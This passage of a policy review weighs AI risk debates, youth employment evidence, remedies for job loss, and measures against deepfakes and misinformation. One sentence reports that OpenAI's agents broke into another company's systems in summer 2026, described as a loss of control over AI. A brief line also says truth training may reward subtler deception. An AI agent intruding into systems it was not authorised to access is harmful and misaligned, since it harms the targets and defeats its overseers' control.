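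The story shows that the accumulative route is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that is coping badly. Societies also adapt, which is why her diagram includes partial recoveries.

The two routes also call for different remedies. Work against fraud and disinformation could reduce accumulative risk by making society more resilient, but it would do little against a system that nobody could switch off. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications, so a reader convinced by her argument still has to decide which harms matter most.

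### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast that the gravest warnings depend on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and argue that the right remedies look very different if people stop picturing AI as humanlike. They describe this view as their median expectation, not a certainty, and attach no probabilities to it.

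"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends building societal resilience. It also calls on governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. It warns that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with those who warn of superintelligence is therefore about what to do, not about whether catastrophic risks deserve any attention. Their essay also gives governments no reason to ignore present harms. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or displaced workers.

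The most direct reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, with each version helping to build a better one. The resulting models would be so capable that current judgements about what AI cannot do would no longer apply. If this is right, resilience may come too late, because defences that people build over decades would face systems that improve in months.

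oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't count against its claims. Comforting beliefs can be correct.

The dispute doesn't prevent cooperation, since members of both camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle position is hard to find. The two sides start from different views of how technology changes the world, and people committed to one view struggle to understand the other. A compromise policy could be too drastic if AI is a normal technology and too weak if AI can improve itself.

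The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes a "mirage" view in current policy debate, whose supporters consider AI overhyped and count the distraction of policymakers among its risks. Yet the line between present and speculative harms has become harder to draw. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which was both a documented, present harm and a failure to keep AI under control.

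### Two remedies as a test

Two remedies show where these positions actually conflict. One is to require a third-party audit before a company releases a powerful model. Trippenbach and colleagues include audits among the measures that could result from public anger over a present harm and also reduce catastrophic risk. The other is nonproliferation, which means limiting control of the most capable models to a few actors, for instance by banning the release of their weights.

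The table shows what each position seems to imply. Apart from Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to nonproliferation, these are inferences and not stated policies.

| Position | Third-party audits | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings distract from present harms | For, if auditors also check for bias and privacy | Against, because it strengthens a few large companies |
| Warnings and present concerns can coexist | For | Depends on the size of the risk |
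| Harms accumulate | For, because audits can catch small failures early | Divided: fewer people could misuse AI, but power would be more concentrated |
| AI is a normal technology | For, because audits reduce uncertainty | Against, because it relies on a single point of control |
| AI will soon improve itself | For, but audits may not keep up | For, because society may not have time to adapt |

Audits have supporters on every side of the debate, but they still involve trade-offs. An auditor with 100 working days who spends 80 on biological weapons has 20 left for discrimination. Still, once a law gives outsiders access to a model, adding a second test is much easier than getting that access in the first place. The distraction argument then becomes a dispute about what auditors should test, which a regulator can settle by setting a minimum amount of testing for each kind of harm.

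Nonproliferation offers no such compromise, since a developer either releases a model's trained parameters or does not. Banning release takes a useful tool from small companies and from researchers who want to inspect the model for bias, but a government that allows release cannot recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous. Because release cannot be undone, there is a case for caution, but only if the danger is serious enough to justify the concentration of power a ban would bring, and the two camps disagree about whether it is.

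Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this choice in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Resilience requires better everyday policymaking, and they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it when special measures against a few AI companies are easier to justify. They expect governments that keep putting off this work to end up with more onerous and less effective restrictions.

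## What is proposed for job loss, inequality and concentrated economic power?

The fear is that AI will do tasks more cheaply than the workers employers now pay, and that new kinds of work won't appear fast enough to employ the people it replaces. Money that used to go to workers as wages would then go to the owners of AI companies and of the businesses that use their systems. The specialists in the Delphi study gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations.

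Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $50,000 a year each. AI then does half the work for $500,000 a year, and the firm lets 50 people go. It saves $2.5 million in wages, or $2 million after paying for the AI. If it has strong competitors, it will probably have to pass much of that on to customers in lower prices, but without competitors its owners can keep the money. An AI supplier without rivals could charge $2 million for the same service, which would leave the firm with only $500,000.

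The second step is the least certain. Each unit of output now takes half as much labour, so if lower prices double the firm's sales, it needs all 100 people again. In earlier waves of automation, people kept finding work and real wages rose, but that is an analogy and not evidence about AI.

The best-known forecast of job losses came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years (Marketplace, *The tough job market for new college grads*, 2025). That period runs until spring 2030, so the forecast could still prove correct. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred (Fairlie and Wu, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, 2026).

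### What the employment data show

ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, has some of the most detailed data on the question. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could help automate, then measured how employment in each group had changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

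Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so there is no sign here of job loss across the whole economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three, a fall of about 19% relative to those three groups.

The 19% figure in headlines is a shortfall compared with other young workers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

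Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, since dismissals and resignations did not rise. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than what people learn on the job.

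They do not claim that AI caused the gap. In one comparison of the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the exposed group. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9.1 points and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Something other than AI may therefore be hurting young graduates in general. But AI may affect graduates most because of the kind of work they do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. Employment in the two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

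### Is remote work to blame?

New employees need supervision and learn a lot from nearby colleagues. Both are harder when staff work from home, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced applicants. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that earlier studies may have mistaken this effect of remote work for an effect of AI, because the same occupations are exposed to both. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both remote work and AI, electricians rank near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

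They tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

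Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, which reduced the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2 points. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because one concerns the junior share of new hires and the other the number of young people in work. The payroll data also run into 2026, when AI systems were more capable.

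Other evidence favours the remote-work explanation. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard University points out that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. This timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline, though it could have made it worse.

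Lambert and Schindler think managers can learn to train junior staff remotely, but that governments would need more drastic remedies if AI were the main cause. They do not rule out large effects of AI on other parts of the labour market, or after 2025.

### The graduates of 2026

Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect on students who graduated in 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and compared June through August with the same months in earlier years because graduate unemployment always rises in summer.

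Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% that summer, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek news report. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%. Unemployment among young graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. A wider measure, which includes graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, was nearly two points higher but did not rise significantly either.

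These findings are compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, yet the payroll data would show one fewer young programmer. Employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP data fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The harm so far may be more in worse first jobs than in unemployment, and an unemployment rate does not measure job quality.

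Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. They also cite a study of an online freelance platform, which found that writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. But demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

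*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that unemployment among American graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points, while hours and pay rose for the graduates who remained in work. The decline in employment was among young workers without a degree, who get little attention in a debate focused on graduates.

There is less evidence for the last step, the shift of income from workers to owners. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) claims that AI has raised productivity without a matching rise in wages. The paper was published by the FII Institute, which runs an investment conference in Riyadh. It describes the shift towards capital as long-standing. Because the shift began before generative AI, it does not show how much AI has contributed.

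### Seven remedies

| Remedy | How it would work | Who pays | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teaches people skills for jobs that have vacancies | Governments, sometimes employers | Governments, colleges and employers |
| Wage insurance | Makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job | Taxpayers | Legislatures |
| Tax on automation or AI use | Makes it dearer to replace workers, and raises money | Firms that use or sell AI, and their customers | Legislatures and tax authorities |
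| Unconditional cash | Pays people regularly whether or not they work | Taxpayers | Legislatures |
| Public shares in AI profits | A public fund owns shares in companies and pays out the returns | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the fund buys the shares | Legislatures, or companies that volunteer |
| Limits on AI-only dismissal | A person has to check a decision before an employer acts on it | Employers | Legislatures |
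| Competition policy | Stops mergers and contracts that keep rivals out | Dominant firms, through lower profits | Competition authorities and courts |

If job losses are coming through reduced hiring, as the payroll data suggest, several of these remedies miss the people worst affected so far. Rules on dismissal protect people who already have jobs, and wage insurance is based on an earlier wage, so neither helps a 22-year-old who can't find a first job.

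### Retraining

Job training has a mixed record, but sector-based programmes have done well in randomised trials. They prepare people for particular jobs in industries that are short of staff, such as health care or computer support, and work with employers there. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed the trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training. The gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid industries, and less from getting more of them into work.

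However, the programmes served low-wage workers and screened applicants, so the results may not hold for an accountant in her fifties or for people who would fail the screening. The results also depend on choosing the right industry. Computer support was a good choice in the 2010s, but AI may now automate it.

### Wage insurance

People who lose a job often have to accept lower pay in the next one, and some stay unemployed for months while they look for something better. Wage insurance makes a lower-paid job easier to accept by replacing part of the lost pay. The United States has offered it to workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of international trade. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 a year could receive up to $4,000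 a year, or $8,000 in total.

The age limit made a good natural experiment because people who lose their jobs just before and just after they turn 50 are much alike, but only the second group qualifies. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared the two groups using census records and found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they went back to work sooner.

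*Wage Insurance* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), a shorter account for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the scheme also saved the government money on net, because workers collected fewer benefits and paid more tax. The higher long-run earnings are evidence against the worry that wage insurance pushes people into bad jobs where they get stuck.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) studied the same programme in Virginia, and its results suggest that the programme's training and wage insurance had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. That makes wage insurance attractive, since nobody has to guess which skills will be in demand, but workers still need to find a new job to benefit from it.

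### Unconditional cash

Cash payments have the advantage of reaching people who have never had a job. The largest American trial, by the non-profit OpenResearch, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Altman helped fund the study, but independent academics analysed the results.

In a 2024 working paper, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who received cash payments worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, so someone who received $12,000 a year was still about $10,500 better off. Recipients did not move into the better jobs that supporters of cash payments had hoped for.

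People disagree about whether the fall in working hours is a problem. It is one for a government that needs workers to pay taxes. But if AI left too few jobs for everyone, a little less competition for them would be harmless or even welcome.

### Why mass displacement could be different

All of this evidence comes from economies where most people who wanted a job could find one. A training programme for 500 people in a city with thousands of vacancies can place nearly everybody. If AI removed those vacancies, the same programme would mainly change who got the remaining jobs.

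*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment on job-search help for educated young people in 235 local labour markets in France. The experiment randomly varied both who got help and what share of job seekers got it in each area. Those who got help found stable work faster, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial, which only compares people who got help with people who did not, would have missed this displacement and overstated the benefit.

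Wage insurance has a similar weakness, because its benefits come from getting people back to work quickly. A worker whose whole occupation is shrinking may find no new job, or only jobs that pay so much less that covering half the difference helps little. The trade programme also covered only a limited pay gap for workers from particular factories, and was funded by taxes on the rest of the economy.

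The cash trial was too small to affect prices, wages or taxes in Texas and Illinois, while a national scheme would affect all three. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, so few had reason to give up a career. Evidence on permanent payments comes from Alaska, which has paid almost every resident an annual dividend from an oil-funded state investment fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

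### What would $1,000 a month cost?

The 2020 census counted 258.3 million adults in the United States. Paying each of them the OpenResearch amount would cost:

258.3 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.1 trillion a year

The federal government collected about $530 billion in corporate income tax in fiscal year 2024 and about $4.9 trillion in total revenue, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The payments would cost nearly six times as much as the corporate tax raised, or 63% of all federal revenue. At the 21% tax rate, $530 billion in tax implies taxable profits of about $2.5 trillion, or somewhat more because companies also claim tax credits. Even taking that entire $2.5 trillion would not cover the payments.

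These are gross figures. Many people would pay the money back in higher taxes, and the government could cut some existing benefits. A scheme limited to people who had lost work would cost far less, at $120 billion a year for 10 million people, which is less than a quarter of what the corporate tax raised. But officials would have to decide who had lost work because of AI, and a graduate who has never been hired would find it hard to prove that AI was the reason.

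AI could make such payments more affordable by making the economy much larger. But the government now depends heavily on taxing wages. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, so a large shift of income from workers to companies would shrink the government's main source of funding just as more people needed help.

### Taxing automation or AI use

A tax on automation is meant to slow the replacement of workers and raise money from those who profit from it. There is some evidence that current taxes favour machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. In their model, cutting taxes on labour would raise employment. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because the result depends on how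 well the model describes the economy.

The practical problem with taxing automation is defining it. Most software saves somebody some work, and the same chatbot may replace one employee and make another more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among young people only where AI was mainly replacing human tasks, so a tax on all AI use would also discourage uses that seem to do no harm to jobs. Cutting taxes on wages is easier than defining a tax on automation, which is an argument for doing that first.

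Taxing AI companies' sales avoids the problem of definition but raises little at low rates. Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. On sales of $100 billion, this would raise $3 billion, or about $12 a year for each American adult. Paying each adult $1,000 a month at the same rate would require yearly AI sales of more than $100 trillion, which is close to the world's entire annual output.

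If one country acted alone, companies would also have a reason to move their sales or data centres elsewhere. Many employers in the British survey opposed a tax on replacing workers with AI.

### Public shares in AI profits

A public fund that owned shares would receive part of AI profits without anyone having to define automation. Altman proposed a version in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give the fund new or existing shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, landowners would pay a 2.5% tax on the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares.

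The Alaskan fund shows that a government can run such a scheme for decades and that the payments become popular. But it started with oil the state already owned. A fund for AI would have to buy its shares at market prices or take them from shareholders, who would probably sue.

The fund would again have to be very large to matter. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each American adult about $155 a year. Public ownership of shares in AI companies makes more sense as insurance against the extreme case in which those companies earn a large part of national income. The payments would then grow with their profits, and little would be lost if that never happened. Ownership also gives the government a stake in the success of the companies it regulates, which is a reason to keep the fund's managers separate from the regulators.

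### California's rules on dismissal

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on AI at work, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026). One of them, Senate Bill 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person confirm the result from other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews, and must give the employee written notice, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

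National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* illustrates the law with the example of software that reads time cards and flags an employee as often absent. If a reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave, the reviewer has to discard the result.

The law restricts employers' use of AI to make decisions, but it does not stop them from dismissing people because AI can do their jobs more cheaply. It also does not cover hiring, where the payroll data show the damage. A broader bill in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, but Newsom vetoed it. He said it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reported.

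A companion law, Senate Bill 951, deals more directly with the replacement of workers. California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days at a workplace with at least 75 people. From January 2027, if the layoffs are wholly or substantially caused by AI or other automation, the notice must also say so at the top and list the jobs, tasks and type of technology involved. The state will publish summaries.

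Neither law has taken effect, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. The notices won't save any jobs, but they could provide better data on which layoffs AI has caused. Employers may give another reason to avoid naming AI, and firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave won't have to report anything.

### Competition policy

Competition policy tries to stop a few companies from gaining so much power, whereas the other remedies mostly redistribute money after those companies have earned it. Authorities can block mergers, forbid contracts that shut out rivals, or require a dominant company to share something competitors need. In September 2025, for instance, an American judge who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini chatbot.

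One historical case suggests that forcing a dominant company to share its technology can increase innovation. In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone industry, settled a competition case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out of the market.

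If AI is similar, giving rivals access to a leading model would achieve little as long as a few companies controlled the computing power or the customers. But the comparison is loose, because patents are public documents that anyone can copy, while running an advanced model is expensive.

Competition would probably help consumers more than displaced workers. In the example of the firm with 100 employees, strong competition passes the $2 million to customers through lower prices, so the 50 people who lost their jobs gain only what they save as shoppers.

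More companies at the frontier could also worsen races between developers, which the Delphi experts rated about as severe as power centralisation, by adding pressure to release models before they are safe. An agreement among companies to slow down would remove some of that pressure, but it can break competition law. A government that wants both competition and safety could require every developer to meet the same safety standards, so that none gains an advantage by skipping tests. It could also explicitly permit limited cooperation on safety while still forbidding companies to fix prices or divide up customers.

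## What is proposed against false information, deepfakes and fraud?

Public debate often treats four different problems as one. A chatbot may give a voter the wrong date by mistake. A campaign or a foreign government may spread falsehoods on purpose. A criminal may copy someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money. A teenager may use AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image without her consent. The last three can involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

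A remedy for one of these problems often does little about the others. A "made with AI" label does not correct a wrong date. It also offers little comfort to a classmate shown in a deepfake, because the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

### How large is each problem?

Mistakes are the easiest to measure, since researchers can ask many chatbots the same questions and check the answers. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked chatbots when, where and how Americans could vote. Accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, and was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. One error in every 12 to 20 answers is a poor record for questions about how to vote. However, only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026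 election.

The best figures on propaganda cover how much of it people produce. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found almost 300 AI-generated ads before the November midterms, with more than $187 million spent on them. It had found about $50,000 of such spending in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Some of these ads only used AI to enhance the picture and were not deepfakes, as the project's researchers explain in Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026).

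The number of posts from fake accounts is a poor guide to how many people see them. The monitoring company Cyabra estimated that one in nine posts about six midterm races showed signs of coming from fake or coordinated accounts. But posts from real users received 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026).

The figures on fraud are the weakest. Veriff, which sells identity checks, recorded a 300% rise in deepfake-related fraud attempts against businesses in 2026, according to CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026). Veriff has a commercial interest in high figures, and this one counts attempts rather than losses. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That total includes scams that didn't involve AI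 and leaves out victims who never reported their losses.

Counts of sexual deepfakes are also rough, and the following figures don't show how many victims there are. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that apps for making them have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, and that Grok, the chatbot built into X, contributed to millions of such images, some of them of minors. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found fifty members of the European Parliament associated with deepfake pornography.

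### Can AI change people's minds?

False information was among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study, and propaganda does much more damage if it persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a team including researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

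| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, so audiences are unlikely to filter out false claims themselves.

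Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

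If a hypothetical campaign got 2% of the electorate to hold one such conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.26 points immediately (0.02 × 12.9) and by 0.04 points months later. A shift of that size would matter only in a very close race, and people who change their opinion on a policy may not change their vote. Repeated conversations might add up, but the study did not test this. Getting even 2% would be hard, because the study's participants were paid volunteers and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

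### What happened in real elections

More than 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads in the midterms supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Opponents used deepfakes to attack two Democrats, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, but both won. Strategists thought many of the ads were too absurd to work. One showed El-Sayed and other Democrats hiding inside a Trojan horse.

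These results don't show that the ads had no effect, because Democrats won across the country and nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the ads. The election also didn't test the laboratory findings, since an ad cannot reply to a voter's objections.

The evidence from 2024 is similar. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results, partly because mass persuasion is difficult and campaigns struggle to reach their target voters. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025) also concludes that the predicted catastrophe did not happen, but adds that missing data leave AI's true effect unclear.

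Foreign operations often failed to find an audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that an Iranian operation did better by placing almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Election results also cannot show a gradual loss of trust. If convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

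### How watermarks, provenance records and detectors work

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that software adds while a model generates content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule divides the possible words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the software makes the model more likely to pick a favoured word. Anyone who has the rule can check a text by counting its favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured, give or take 7. A count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts.

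A watermark in a text is strong evidence that a particular model wrote it, but not that the text is false. The absence of a watermark proves little, because some developers don't add one, editing can weaken it, and people who run an open-weight model can leave it out.

A *signed provenance record* documents where a file came from. The camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the device and any edits, and signs the result with a secret cryptographic key. Viewers can check the signature with the corresponding public key. If anyone has altered the file since it was signed, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the record. The record cannot show that the scene was genuine, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event. Many genuine pictures have no record, since older devices don't create one and some websites remove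 it.

*Automatic detectors* look for statistical traces of AI in content that has no mark. Developers train them on real and synthetic examples, and they then score each new item. Suppose that 1% of a million images are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 9,000 synthetic images and 49,500 real ones, so about 85% of the flagged images will be real. General chatbots are a poor substitute for a dedicated detector. In tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, most could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves, Ahmed reports.

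*Visible labels* tell viewers what a platform or publisher has concluded from these signals, or what the uploader has declared, so they repeat any errors and omissions. Only 27% of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October had a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). In one Texas ad, the label appeared for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187m spent on AI political ads in US*.

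### Do labels change what people believe?

Labelling content as AI-generated can make people doubt it even when it is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2024) reports a test with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had three times the effect.

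Labeling a text as AI-generated can make readers doubt its accuracy without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 people in Britain. A label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article about a proposed policy but did not change support for the policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policy. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them did not significantly change that effect or readers' willingness to share the messages.

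Labelling only some items can also give the rest undeserved credibility. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines. People were willing to share 16% of the false headlines with a warning and 36% of those without one, compared with 30% of false headlines when none carried a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy. These warnings marked headlines as false rather than as AI-generated, so AI labels may have a smaller effect. But when only a quarter of AI-generated ads carry a disclaimer, viewers could easily take the others for real footage.

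### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act has required disclosure of AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Developers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, although those with systems already on sale had until 2 December. Organisations that publish deepfakes must tell their audience that the content is artificial, but this duty does not cover purely personal use, and a covert foreign operation is unlikely to comply. The experiments suggest that labels alone will do little to make content less persuasive, but the machine-readable marks could help platforms and researchers trace where it came from.

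The United States has no equivalent federal rule. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, and not all of them require a disclaimer, according to KPBS.

None of these measures makes chatbots more accurate. Developers can train models to give true answers, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this requires defining truth first and can inadvertently reward subtler deception. For questions about voting, a simpler remedy is to send users to the election office's website.

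### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers services that lack adequate safeguards against such use. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta about the availability of "nudification" apps on their services.

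UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. One day is too short to judge a law, but enforcing it against websites based outside the EU will remain difficult.

The US Take It Down Act restricts the publication of intimate images rather than the tools used to make them. Since May 2025 it has been a crime to knowingly publish such images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

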